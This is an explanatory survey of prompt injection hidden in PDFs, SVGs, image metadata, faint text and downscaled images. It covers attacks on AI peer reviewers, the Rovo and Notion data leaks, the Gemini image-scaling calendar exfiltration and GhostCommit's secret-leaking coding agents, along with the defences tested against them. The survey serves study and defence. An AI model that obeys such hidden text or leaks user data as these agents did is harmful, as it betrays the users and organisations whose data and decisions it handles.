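The researchers also scanned the fonts with 60 antivirus programs, and none flagged them. That isn't surprising, since a font with the wrong letters in it contains no malicious code. The experiments don't show whether altered fonts work better on models than white text does, because the researchers varied the wording, position and number of copies but not the hiding method. In principle, the model receives the same characters either way. The advantage of an altered font is that it evades people and software that looks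 for invisible text.

### Hidden instructions to reviewers

Academic peer review has produced the most experiments on hidden PDF text, partly because authors have tried it on reviewers. Most conferences forbid reviewers from having a chatbot write their reviews, but some reviewers do it anyway. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, cites an earlier study that found many papers with hidden instructions to give a positive review. Some commentators defended the authors, arguing that the instructions would affect only reviewers who cheated. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, explicitly banned such hidden instructions for 2026.

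Keuper first tested whether hidden text in a PDF reaches the model. ChatGPT and the extraction library PyMuPDF both picked up white text and tiny text. Mistral OCR, a commercial document reader, also picked them up from the PDF file, but not from a picture of the page. Google's Gemini web chat missed the hidden text, apparently because it worked from pictures. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) converts papers with a tool that keeps hidden text layers. The paper describes this as equivalent to what commercial chat services do, but Keuper's results suggest that this depends on the service.

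Keuper then had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. Among human reviewers, 43% of ratings had favoured acceptance. GPT-5 mini favoured acceptance for 54% of the papers without an inserted instruction, 100% with an instruction to praise the paper, and 0% with an instruction to criticise it. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 94%, 100% and 0%, so an author would have gained little by inserting the instruction to praise.

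In this main test, however, Keuper put the sentence in the user's message, just before the text of the paper, rather than hiding it in the PDF. A model could easily take it for the reviewer's own opinion there, which probably makes the attack look stronger than it would be in practice. Three models, including Llama 3.1 70B, barely reacted, but more than half of their reviews also gave scores that weren't on the scale. They seem to have resisted the attack only because they were bad at following instructions in general.

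Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, used the PDFs of 484 papers accepted by ICML, a machine-learning conference. At the bottom of each first page, they added white text instructing the model to reject the paper. They made four versions of each PDF, each with the instruction in a different language, and gave the first 6,000 characters of each version to a Llama 3 model, which scored the paper out of ten.

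| Language of the hidden text | Average change in score | Papers with a harsher decision | Papers that went from accept to strong reject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | −6.16 | 99.2% | 52.5% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.0% | 42.4% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 88.0% | 22.1% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 19.8% | 0% |

The English, Japanese and Chinese effects are very large. The researchers think the Arabic text failed because models get less training in following Arabic instructions. That could be right, but the cause could also be extraction. Arabic runs from right to left, extractors often garble it, and the paper doesn't report checking that the sentence came out intact.

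In the Arabic row, the average score hardly moved, but the decision changed for 37% of papers, almost as often for the better as for the worse. So the hidden line changed many decisions even though the model apparently didn't follow it. Some of the decision changes in the other languages may also be noise, although noise can't explain a six-point drop in the average score.

The study covers one small open model, and no real author would ask for a rejection. Asking for a positive review is more realistic but has a smaller effect, because scores start high. *MMReview* (2025) added such a request to the prompts of a range of models, and most raised their scores by one or two points. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) put tiny white text in the conclusions of rejected papers, but one review system usually cut papers off before the conclusion. To test that system, the researchers had to add the text to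 the model's input themselves.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) also uses an altered font instead of white text to hide its instructions, arguing that people would find the font harder to detect.

*Publish to Perish* (2025) points out that hidden text can also help a conference by discouraging reviewers from using a model or exposing those who do. Dishonest authors use the same technique, so it is hard to define an attack by the hiding alone.

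### Leaks from workplace assistants

An assistant with access to company data can do more damage than a reviewer's chatbot, which can only write a bad review. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published in August 2026, describes an attack on Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's workplace software. Rovo can search Jira, where teams track tasks as "tickets", and Confluence, where they keep internal documents.

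In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user uploads a document called "Backlog Guide", which contains a hidden instruction, and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as it should, but then adds what it finds to the end of a web address on the attacker's server and opens that address. The server logs every address requested, so the attacker can read the tickets and documents in the logs. A user who returns to the chat later sees suggested ticket updates and no trace of the leak.

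PromptArmor, a security firm, doesn't say whether the file or document that carried the hidden text was a PDF, or how it hid the text. That matters little for the leak, which depended on Rovo's tool for opening web addresses. The tool would open any address, including one Rovo had just built from private data. Turning off web search for the whole organisation didn't help, because that setting didn't disable the tool.

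PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click", but The Hacker News (2026) objects that the victim still has to upload the file and make a request. The attack can then send data out without the user's approval. The Hacker News also notes that Rovo could leak only what the signed-in user was allowed to see. It adds that neither PromptArmor nor a second firm, which had found a separate flaw in Rovo's links, reported any attacks on real organisations.

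PromptArmor says it reported the flaw to Atlassian on May 23, received a case number and thanks two days later, followed up twice, and heard nothing more before it published on August 5. Atlassian fixed the link flaw on July 8, but The Hacker News could not confirm a fix for the hidden instructions as of August 8. In April, Colon (2026) had told users in *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?* that such files could not trick Rovo, because it treats uploaded files as data and not as commands. PromptArmor's demonstration contradicts that claim, which came from an outside expert on Atlassian's community forum and was not an official statement.

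An earlier PromptArmor case did use a PDF. According to hapticpaper's *Notion AI* (2026), a summary of the firm's work, hidden instructions in a résumé got the assistant in Notion, a notes and database app, to add an image to a hiring tracker, with the tracker's text in the image's web address. Notion asked the user whether to trust the address, but the browser had already requested the image, so the text leaked even if the user refused.

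### The sixth problem

In all of these cases, the model clearly shouldn't have followed the hidden instructions. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harder case. Howard made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked the same on the page, with five problems and an optional challenge. The second version also had a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation, only in the PDF's text layer. Howard gave each version to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

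With the normal quiz, both assistants solved the problems on the page. With the altered one, both also knowingly solved the hidden sixth problem, and got it right. Claude explained on its answer sheet that the problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as "document content, not instructions", but it still solved the problem.

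The hidden text also asked the assistants to identify their provider and version, to do something involving a cryptographic signature, and to repeat a phrase from *The Shining*. Neither assistant visibly followed these requests, which were obviously addressed to an AI, but both accepted the hidden text that looked like part of the quiz. Howard ran each combination only once, so his results can't give a failure rate.

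Howard is concerned that the hidden problem enlarged the assignment. The teacher asked for answers to a quiz, and the total of six problems came from the file, not the teacher. But a file always determines that to some extent. If you ask someone to answer a quiz without listing the questions, you want them to get the questions from the quiz.

Imagining the same words in ordinary black print can separate the two issues. If the instruction in Backlog Guide to send company tickets to a stranger's server had been visible, obeying it would still have been a security failure on Rovo's part, because a document has no authority to order that. Hiding the text only kept the user from noticing it. If the sixth problem had been printed on the quiz, solving it would have been correct. The model did nothing wrong by reading it as a quiz problem. The fault is in the extraction, which violated what Liu and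 Ming call soundness.

This second kind of failure can be harmful. If the quiz were an invoice and the sixth problem an extra charge, an agent that pays invoices would lose money through ordinary reading. Howard's case was benign because a wrong answer sheet does little harm and both assistants mentioned the discrepancy. They would have done even better to leave the sixth problem out and ask the teacher about it. But models shouldn't ignore all text missing from the visible page, because they would also lose the searchable text behind a scan and the descriptions that PDF authors write for blind readers.

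### Why a page image doesn't expose the mismatch

OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs send the model page images as well as text, so it could in principle find the white line, but the images often don't help. When Liu and Ming sent their 25 kinds of PDF through OpenAI's API, GPT-5.4 presented the hidden or altered text as the document's content for 21 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 15 through Anthropic's API. Liu and Ming read every successful summary and didn't count those where the model only warned about hidden text.

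The researchers counted a kind of PDF as successful against a service if it worked at least once in ten tries. Across all seven services, 161 of the 169 successful combinations of document and service worked at least eight times out of ten. In 1,260 trials on clean versions of the same documents, the false text never appeared in an answer.

Models don't seem to routinely compare the text with the picture. If they did, more capable models should do better, but Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ a lot in ability and all failed on the same 15 kinds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed on three fewer kinds than GPT-5.4, and all three hide text by its position or size. Liu and Ming attribute that improvement to a change in how OpenAI processes the files, not to the model getting better at detecting discrepancies.

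Even a model that compared the PDF's text with the page image could easily miss the white line. It would have to search the whole image to notice that a sentence is absent. Small print may be unreadable in the image, so a missing line could just mean low resolution. The false text can also be very short. In some of Liu and Ming's tests, it was three extra characters at the end of a visible code. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 mostly ignored whole hidden paragraphs but was still misled by many of these short additions.

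Giving models images as well as text seems to help a little. In *MMReview*, models that received both were less susceptible to the request for a positive review. Howard's two assistants also detected the mismatch, though he couldn't tell how either had processed the PDF.

Giving the model only images of the pages, without the extracted text, works much better. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025), a study of white text in 100 conference papers, states that its attack wouldn't affect a system that reads only page images. Liu and Ming's results for Gemini's web chat, which apparently switches to text extraction for long PDFs, support this. None of the 25 kinds worked in PDFs of one, 40 or 80 pages. At 120 pages, with the altered page at the end, 21 worked, and users got no notice of the switch.

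## When does a model read an SVG's source or an image's metadata?

Suppose the supplier sends the invoice as an SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) file, a format designers use for logos, icons and charts because it stays sharp at any size. An SVG is a text file of drawing instructions in XML, a general format for labelled data, whereas a photo file stores the colour of every pixel. One line of the SVG might draw a grey box near the bottom of the page, and the next might write "Total" inside it. Anyone can open the file in a text editor and read these lines.

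An SVG can also contain words that don't appear in the drawing. It can have a title and description for screen readers, metadata for cataloguing software, and comments the designer left for colleagues. It can place text outside the visible area or draw it in the background colour.

### Three ways to open an SVG

Whether these words reach a model depends on how software opens the file:

1. **As a picture.** A program *rasterizes* the SVG, which means turning the drawing into a grid of pixels, and sends the model only the result.
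2. **As text or code.** If a user asks a coding agent to change the colour of a logo, the agent will probably open the source, and everything in it enters the context.
3. **As part of a web page.** If a developer pastes the SVG's code into the page's HTML, the browser adds its elements to the DOM, and a browsing agent may read them there. If the page only links to the SVG as an image, those elements stay out of the page's DOM, and the agent normally gets just the alt text.

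The table shows what survives. Its last two columns assume that the SVG's code is in the page.

| Part of the SVG | Picture | Source | DOM | Accessibility tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title | No | Yes | Yes | Normally yes, as the drawing's name |
| Description | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly, as a longer description |
| Metadata block | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comment | No | Yes | Yes | No |
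| Text outside the visible area | No | Yes | Yes | Normally yes |
| Text in the background colour | Not noticeably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Letters converted to outlines | Yes | Only as coordinates | Only as coordinates | No |

The last row is the reverse of the others. Designers often convert letters to outlines so that a drawing doesn't depend on a particular font. The words then appear in the picture, but the source contains only the coordinates of curves. A text filter run on the source won't find the words, but a model that looks at the picture can read them.

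When a button contains only an SVG icon, as many do, the browser normally takes the button's accessible name from the icon's title. If the portal's "approve" button is a green tick whose SVG title is "Download PDF", an agent that reads the accessibility tree gets the wrong name for the button, just as it would from a false ARIA label.

### Do vision models parse SVG source?

Some blog posts claim that a model reads an SVG's source whenever someone shows it the image. According to InstaTunnel's *Multimodal Prompt Injection*, vision models parse the XML to understand how the image is built, and so can obey an instruction in its description tags. The post claims that researchers demonstrated in 2025 that models pay close attention to these tags, but it doesn't cite a study. Its main example, a finance agent that opens an SVG invoice and runs a destructive database command, is hypothetical. It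 also quotes a security executive but labels the quote as fictional.

SVG isn't on Anthropic's or OpenAI's lists of accepted image formats. Anthropic's *Vision* lists JPEG, PNG, GIF and WebP for Claude. OpenAI's *Images and vision* lists the same formats for its API, except that GIFs can't be animated, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* lists PNG, JPEG and non-animated GIF. All of these formats store pixels.

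The providers then divide the image, which no longer contains any XML, into small squares, 28 pixels wide for Claude and 32 for many of OpenAI's models. Each square becomes one or more tokens.

InstaTunnel's finance agent could receive the hidden description only if its developer passed on the SVG's source as text. Converting the SVG to a PNG first would remove the description, and InstaTunnel sensibly recommends this as a defence. The attack therefore depends on how the application handles the SVG, not on a general behaviour of vision models.

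tianpan.co's *Prompt Injection in Multimodal Inputs* describes the mechanism more carefully. In its account, an image renderer draws a harmless graphic while an XML parser exposes the instructions in the file's text. That's right for an application that uses an XML parser, though the post doesn't test one.

Models usually get only an SVG's pixels, but some applications give them the source. *SVGEditBench V2* (2025), a benchmark for editing drawings, puts the SVG code into the prompt together with a request to change it. *Leveraging Large Language Models For Scalable Vector Graphics Processing* (2025) describes SVG4LLM, a specialised model whose vocabulary includes tokens made for SVG. In both cases somebody deliberately supplies the code, and neither paper measures whether a model would obey an instruction in it.

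### The one measurement that includes SVG

The best available test of SVG as a carrier for hidden instructions involves phishing. Some security products ask a model whether a web page is a fake login page, which gives phishers a reason to mislead the model. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) made mock login pages for ten well-known brands and wrote 25 messages meant to mislead the model or break its output. They tested each message in eight places on each brand's page, with a separate page for each combination, for a total of 2,000 pages. One of the places was a transparent SVG at the top of the page.

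The models received the page's HTML, a screenshot and the web address. An attack counted as successful if the model did anything other than report phishing in the required format, including refusing or giving a garbled answer. Without an injected message, all four models classified every page correctly.

With a short prompt, the attacks succeeded on an average of 39.9% of pages with GPT-5, 64.7% with Gemma 3 27B, 65.1% with Grok 4 Fast and 84.7% with Llama 4 Maverick across all eight places. The researchers pooled the results for the SVG with those for tiny text that a script draws on a "canvas" element, so we can't separate the two. Together they generally succeeded less often than page metadata, comments and invisible HTML elements, but Koide and colleagues still call them a significant threat.

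Even a separate figure for SVG would be hard to interpret, because the models had both the HTML and a screenshot. A model could have read completely transparent SVG text only in the HTML, but it might have read very faint text in the screenshot. The researchers found that faint text more easily misled models with better vision, so the screenshots probably contributed to at least some of the successes.

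Many of the messages weren't commands, either. The most effective type claimed that the page was for something harmless, such as university security training, and worked on GPT-5 58.3% of the time. This is evidence that models treat a page's description of itself as true, which is slightly different from following commands.

The researchers' own defence combined warnings that page content is untrusted, a list of each brand's genuine domains, and a check on the output format. It reduced GPT-5's failure rate to 0.3% overall and to below 1% for each group of hiding places, including the group containing SVG. Llama 4 Maverick still failed on 61.7% of pages. A follow-up on 25 real phishing sites didn't include SVG.

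There is little evidence from real attacks. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed thousands of instructions on the web and list one in an ordinary HTML image element. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* reports a live scam page that used many methods, including wrapping an instruction in SVG code, but it reports no confirmed success against a deployed system.

It's therefore well established that an instruction in SVG source can reach a model, but there's little evidence on how often the model will obey it. I expect the rate to be similar to that for other markup, since an SVG comment in the model's context looks much like an HTML or Markdown comment.

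### What image metadata contains

Now suppose the supplier sends a scan of the invoice as a JPEG. There are no drawing instructions in a JPEG, but like a PDF, the file can contain metadata. *MapExif* (2017), about a tool that helps investigators map photos, lists several standards for it. Three are relevant here:

- **EXIF** is what cameras and phones write when they take a picture, such as the date, the exposure and the location. According to *DICODerma* (2021), JPEG, PNG and TIFF files can contain EXIF, but GIFs can't. Most fields are optional, including one for a user's comment.
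- **XMP** is a standard that Adobe created for metadata in XML. Software can put it inside the image or, if it can't change the image, in a separate "sidecar" file, as *A Web Infrastructure for Certifying Multimedia News Content for Fake News Defense* (2021) explains.
- **IPTC** metadata comes from the news industry and covers things like captions, keywords, copyright and contact details.

An attacker would want a field that accepts free text, such as a caption or comment, because a field like exposure time can't hold a sentence. Photographers and ordinary software can edit these fields after the picture is taken. *DICODerma*, for example, uses EXIF fields to store clinical information about skin images. The contents don't have to be true or even about the photo.

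Metadata is also easy to turn into model input. *EXIF as Language* (2023) wrote out the name and value of every tag in one long string to teach a model how photos relate to their camera settings.

General-purpose assistants don't read SVG source or image metadata through their image inputs. Anthropic says that Claude "does not parse or receive any metadata" from images. OpenAI says that its model doesn't process original file names or metadata, and the ChatGPT FAQ repeats this. OpenAI's wording is slightly narrower because it describes what the model processes, not what the service passes to it, but the practical result should be the same. An instruction in the caption field of the supplier's JPEG won't reach either company's model if the clerk just uploads the image.

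### Tools that read metadata into the context

A tool can read the same field and pass it to the model as text. One example is MarkItDown, Microsoft's open-source program for converting documents to Markdown for language models. According to a guide hosted by Mintlify, MarkItDown copies an image's title, caption, description, keywords, artist, author, dates and location into its output. It can do this only if the user has installed ExifTool, a separate program for reading metadata.

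MarkItDown's image converter doesn't extract the words in an image, though developers can have it get a caption from a vision model. Without a caption, the output for the supplier's scan would contain only the metadata, so the model would receive the hidden fields but none of the invoice text that the clerk sees.

When captioning is on, the converter puts the generated caption under a "Description" heading, after the metadata. The metadata can also include a line labelled "Description", which the file's creator controls. A model reading the output could easily confuse the two, especially if an attacker has written that line to sound like a caption.

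These converters can be connected to assistants. Real Python's *Python MarkItDown* explains that users can link the program to Claude Desktop through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way to give models tools. Glama's *image-to-markdown*, a similar tool, takes the location of an image and returns Markdown "with metadata and descriptions". Claude can therefore read a photo's caption field through a tool even if Anthropic's statement about Claude's image input is true.

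Coding agents can read an image's metadata without a special converter. To check a picture's size or type, an agent may run a file-inspection command, and some of these commands also print comments and other metadata. Photo catalogues are another likely source, because an assistant searching one for a user needs the captions and keywords that people search by.

As with a browsing agent's page-text tool, a text filter can catch an instruction in the metadata only if it checks the tool's output.

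There doesn't seem to be a published measurement of how often models obey instructions in EXIF, XMP or IPTC fields, or a well-documented attack that used them, though either could exist. A post on tianpan.co warns that EXIF data can carry an injection but gives no example, and its success rates are for other methods, such as hiding text in pixels. The closest case is Bowbridge's anecdote about the purchasing agent and the supplier quote, which involved a document's metadata rather than an image's. The software documentation is good evidence that metadata can reach a model, but the risk that the model will obey instructions in it is an inference from how models treat other text.

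### Files that two programs read as different types

A program can identify a file's type from its extension, a label the sender attached, or the first few bytes of its contents. These can conflict, such as when an attacker gives a text file a name ending in ".png". An image decoder will reject the file, but an agent's file-reading tool may print the text.

A *polyglot*, a single file that is valid as two types, is a more elaborate version of this. JPEG viewers usually stop at the marker that ends the picture, while ZIP programs look for an archive's table of contents near the end of the file. If someone attaches a ZIP archive to the end of a JPEG, a viewer shows the photo and a ZIP program lists the files in the archive, and both are reading the file correctly.

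InstaTunnel also uses "polyglot" for an SVG with a hidden description, which is misleading because every program involved treats the file as an SVG, and they differ only in which parts they use. tianpan.co describes SVGs as valid XML, HTML and images at once. The XML part is unambiguous, since SVG is a kind of XML by definition. The HTML part depends on how the file is labeled. If a server sends it as a web page, the browser will parse it as HTML, and the result may include text that the drawing didn't show.

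An attacker could use a polyglot against the clerk's assistant only if two programs handled the same file. One might check that the supplier's attachment begins like a JPEG and show it to the clerk as a picture. The other might recognise the archive at the end, unpack it and pass the text inside to the model. If the application sends the file only to a provider's image input, the image decoder converts just the picture to pixels, and the text in the archive doesn't reach the model.

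Polyglots are an old problem in web security, where attackers have combined GIF images with Java programs. Nobody knows how often they work on AI agents, and most attackers probably have easier options.

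## Can the picture itself carry instructions that people miss?

Turning the supplier's invoice into pixels removes the white line, but an attacker can also put an instruction in the pixels. A text filter can check words in a picture only if optical character recognition (OCR) transcribes them first. Without a transcription, an instruction that people don't notice may get past both the clerk and the filter.

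### Text too faint for people

The white line disappears from a picture only because its letters have the same pixel values as the page. If the supplier makes the letters slightly grey, the line stays in the picture. Image files typically store a pixel's colour as amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255. Few people would notice small print three or four steps darker than the page, but software can measure the difference. OCR programs often convert a page to pure black and white before reading it, which can turn a faint line into a bold one.

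Brave's researchers, who found the Opera Neon flaw, also used faint text against Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Users can take a screenshot of a page and ask Comet's assistant about it. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib) describes a page with pale blue text on a yellow background. When the user took a screenshot, Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question. The text then instructed the assistant to misuse its browser tools.

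The researchers suspect that Comet used OCR, but they couldn't check because its code isn't public. The method matters for defence because OCR would produce plain text that Perplexity could run through a text filter, whereas a vision model works directly from the pixels and leaves no transcript to check. Brave reported the flaw on October 1, 2025 and published it on October 21. Its post gives no success rate and doesn't mention a fix.

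Brave also tested Fellou, another AI browser, which showed some resistance to hidden instructions but trusted visible ones. For the attack to work, the user only had to ask Fellou to open the attacker's page, because the browser sent the page's content to its model even when the user hadn't asked for a summary.

A model that can read an instruction in a picture won't necessarily follow it. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) tested this with an instruction written on photos of a tiger. Every model could report the words when asked what the text said, but only the larger ones, including LLaVA-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4o, followed the instruction correctly when asked what the image showed.

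The words in that test were plainly visible. For the attack itself, the researchers look for an altered image x′ that achieves

maximum P(ŷ | x′, q), with only a small change allowed to any pixel

where ŷ is the answer the attacker wants and q is the user's question. In words, they want the picture that makes the attacker's answer as likely as possible while still looking like the original.

The tiger result fits Koide and colleagues' finding that faint text on phishing pages misled models with better vision more easily. But the models in the tiger test are now well out of date, so it doesn't show whether today's large models still follow hidden instructions.

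### Text that appears when the image shrinks

Large images cost more to process, so providers often shrink them before the model receives them. Suppose the supplier's invoice is an image of 3840 by 2160 pixels, the size of a 4K screen. According to Anthropic, its API shrinks this to 1456 by 819 for Claude models on the standard tier:

(3840 × 2160) ÷ (1456 × 819) ≈ 7.0

The invoice therefore has about seven source pixels for each one the model receives. Claude 4.7 and later models have a high-resolution tier that reduces the same image to 2576 by 1449, so they receive one pixel for about every 2.2 in the source.

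Software can combine pixels into one in several ways. Say it shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, so each 4-by-4 block becomes one pixel. In one block, the four inner pixels are white (255) and the twelve around them are nearly black (30). On the clerk's screen, these sixteen tiny pixels blend into grey.

| Sampling method | Source pixels it uses for each kept pixel | Result for this block |
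| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbour | The closest one | 255, if the closest is an inner pixel |
| Bilinear | The closest four, as a weighted average | 255 |
| Bicubic | The closest sixteen, with most of the weight on the inner four | 255 |
| Averaging the whole block | All sixteen, equally | 86 |

Bicubic sampling gives the outer pixels slightly negative weights, so the result for this block exceeds 255 and the software caps it at 255. With the first three methods, the model gets pure white where the clerk sees grey. An attacker can choose the heavily weighted pixels to draw letters in the small image, and use the others to keep the large image looking normal. Engineers call this kind of distortion aliasing. Averaging the whole block, or smoothing the picture before sampling it, largely prevents this trick.

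An attacker can hide text more easily when downscaling discards a larger share of the pixels. If a service used nearest-neighbour sampling at Anthropic's standard size, one pixel in seven would reach the model, and the other six could make the image look like an ordinary invoice to the clerk. At the high-resolution size, nearly half the pixels would reach the model, so the letters would be much harder to hide.

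But the attacker chooses how big the image is. Anthropic's API accepts images of up to 8000 by 8000 pixels. Under the resizing rule in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, an image that size would shrink to 1092 by 1092 on the standard tier and 1932 by 1932 on the high-resolution tier, or about 54 and 17 source pixels for each one kept. Anthropic doesn't name the sampling method in its guides, so we can't tell from the sizes alone whether an attack would work.

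The clerk can't rely on opening the file to check it. A picture viewer may show the image at full size or shrink it to fit the window, but it may not use the same size or resizing method as the service that prepares the image for the model.

### The 2025 attacks on Gemini products

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes working attacks on several Google products: Gemini's command-line tool, web page and API, Vertex AI Studio (a site for developers), and Google Assistant on an Android phone. The firm's attacks also worked on Genspark, an AI service from another company.

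The researchers first had to work out how each product shrank images, because software libraries implement the same method in slightly different ways. They used test pictures such as checkerboards and concentric circles, which each method distorts differently. To attack bicubic sampling, they took a picture with large dark areas and adjusted the pixels in those areas that the method weights heavily. When the picture shrank, the background turned red and the letters stayed black, so the text stood out far more than at full size.

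In the most serious demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool a harmless-looking image, and the tool sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. Besides the image being resized, the attack required the user to supply the attacker's picture and the tool to be connected to Zapier, a service that links apps. Zapier's default configuration also made Gemini's tool approve every Zapier action without the user's confirmation.

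The command-line tool offered no preview, so the user never saw the shrunken image. Vertex AI Studio showed the image, but at full size, which could give a user false confidence.

The post gives no success rates. It recommends defences but doesn't report any fix from Google, so it's best read as a record of how these products behaved in August 2025. The summary of a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, extends the idea to other conversions that happen before a model gets its input, such as dithering (imitating shades with patterns of dots) and changes to audio.

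### Showing or refusing the resized image

Trail of Bits recommends that services limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a service has to shrink them, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the result, even in command-line tools. This preview would have exposed the text in the calendar attack if the user had looked, but it would do little when an agent processes a folder of invoices overnight with nobody watching.

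Anthropic's API already returns an error when a developer's program sends Claude's computer-use or browser-use tools a screenshot that exceeds the model's limits. It shrinks other oversized images by default, but the developer can ask for an error instead. Anthropic says this setting is meant to keep click coordinates accurate. If Claude works from a smaller picture than the developer has, its clicks land in the wrong place.

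The setting should also help with security, because the developer would have the exact image that the model will receive and could show it to the user or run OCR on it. The developer still has to shrink the picture, though, and a poor method could reveal the hidden text just as before. PDFs are an exception because Anthropic's servers turn their pages into images at sizes the developer doesn't control, so a picture inside the supplier's PDF could still shrink on the way to the model.

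Trail of Bits considers it more important to limit what an instruction can do after it arrives. It says text in an image shouldn't be able to start a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms it. In the calendar attack, a confirmation prompt would have given the user a chance to stop the email.

### How far an image has to shrink

Text can also appear when software shrinks an image by properly averaging every pixel. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to work large letters into busy scenes such as foliage, woven cloth and reptile scales. At full size, the detail distracts from the letters. Shrinking the image, much like squinting at it, removes the detail and leaves the broad light and dark shapes that form the letters.

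The researchers made 300 of these pictures at 512 by 512 pixels and asked four models to describe each one and report any text. They counted an attack as successful if the model missed the hidden words at full size but reported them in the shrunken version. At 64 by 64 pixels, the success rate was 60% for GPT-4o, 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 63% for Qwen3.5-Plus and 54% for Gemini 3 Flash. The rates were much lower when the same pictures were shrunk less.

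| Size after shrinking | Source pixels for each one kept | Average success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 × 64 | 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 16 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 5.2 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 2.3 | 5.60% |

Anthropic's ratios for a 4K image, 7.0 and 2.2, are near the bottom of this table. The comparison is rough because the researchers designed their pictures for the 64-pixel test, and an attacker could design for another size or send a bigger image. But 64 pixels is extreme, since Claude receives a 512-by-512 image without shrinking, and a picture 64 pixels wide has room for only a few short words.

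Success in this test also means only that the model read the words. The researchers didn't check whether people would miss them, so they don't claim that people would.

They then tested agents based on Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o on web pages that each contained one of the pictures, some ordinary buttons and some buttons the attacker controlled. The Gemini agent noticed the hidden instruction in 68% of cases, up from 37% in a baseline condition, and the GPT-4o agent in 30%, up from 13%. But the Gemini agent took an action the attacker wanted in only 4.0% of cases, compared with a baseline of 2.3%, and the GPT-4o agent in 3.7%, compared with 1.7%. With 300 pictures, those increases are five or six extra cases for each agent, which could easily be chance.

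Ordinary image processing didn't protect against the attack. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the attack worked on 68% of images without a defence and on 67% to 69% after JPEG compression, blurring, and other standard transformations. Blurring probably failed because it removes fine detail and leaves the letters, as shrinking does.

The researchers' own defence, ScaleGuard, reads the text in the full-size image and in nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three sampling methods. It rejects the image if words consistently appear only in the smaller versions. This cut the attack success rate from 61% to 24% and didn't reject any of 70 clean images. When the researchers retrained their image generator on pictures that had evaded ScaleGuard, it still reduced successful attacks from 17 to 6 out of 40. The researchers don't report how long the ten readings per image take.

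In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) report a much higher success rate for attacks that exploit image shrinking. They repeatedly altered images of about 4368 by 4368 pixels, sent them to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used its replies to guide the next change. Their tables show success in 87 of 100 trials with one search method and 91 with another, but the abstract gives 84.5%.

The results are also too weak to show that shrinking attacks usually work. The study used only 20 images and one model. It reports an average of 23 rounds of changes per attack but only about 12 calls to the model, even though each round should need at least one call. The typical change to a pixel was around 20 steps out of 255, which the researchers call imperceptible without describing a test on people.

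### Plain text in an image nobody opens

In July 2026, two researchers showed that attackers don't need to disguise an instruction written in an image if the people and programs checking the file don't look at images. Their attack, GhostCommit, targets coding agents. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* identifies the researchers as Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the University of Missouri-Kansas City.

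The attacker starts by proposing a change to a software project. The change adds a PNG image and a file called AGENTS.md, where projects put instructions for coding agents. This file refers the agent to the image for a coding convention, and the image contains the malicious instruction in text that anyone who opens it can read. A human reviewer sees the PNG only as a binary file in the list of changes, and automated reviewers such as Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit skip images by default.

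If the project accepts the change, the instruction stays there until a developer asks an agent for routine code. The agent reads AGENTS.md, opens the image and follows the supposed convention. It copies the project's passwords and access keys into the new code as a list of numbers. Programs that scan code for leaked passwords don't convert the numbers back into text, so they miss the leak. Once the developer publishes the code, the attacker can decode the list.

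The attack splits its instruction between text and image, and each half has little effect alone. A text filter scanning AGENTS.md finds only a reference to a picture, which is normal in a software project. Without that reference, the agent would have no particular reason to open the PNG. The agent is supposed to follow AGENTS.md, as with the skill files in Wang and colleagues' test, so the image gains authority from the file that mentions it.

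The attacker first has to get the change accepted. The researchers looked at 6,480 proposed changes in 300 active public projects and found that 73% of those accepted had no substantive review by a person or a bot. That suggests weak checking, but it doesn't mean a stranger's change has a 73% chance of getting in unread, because many accepted changes probably come from people the project already trusts.

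The same model behaved differently in different coding tools. According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets in Cursor and Antigravity. In Anthropic's Claude Code, Sonnet read the same convention and refused, saying that leaking secrets would be inappropriate. Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tested.

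NSFOCUS concludes that the security boundaries in a coding tool matter more than the alignment of the model. The comparison does show that the tool matters a great deal. But in Claude Code the model itself identified the request as harmful, so the refusal doesn't seem to have come from a security boundary. Perhaps Claude Code's standing instructions made the model more careful. Neither report gives a success rate or tests which difference between the tools caused the refusal.

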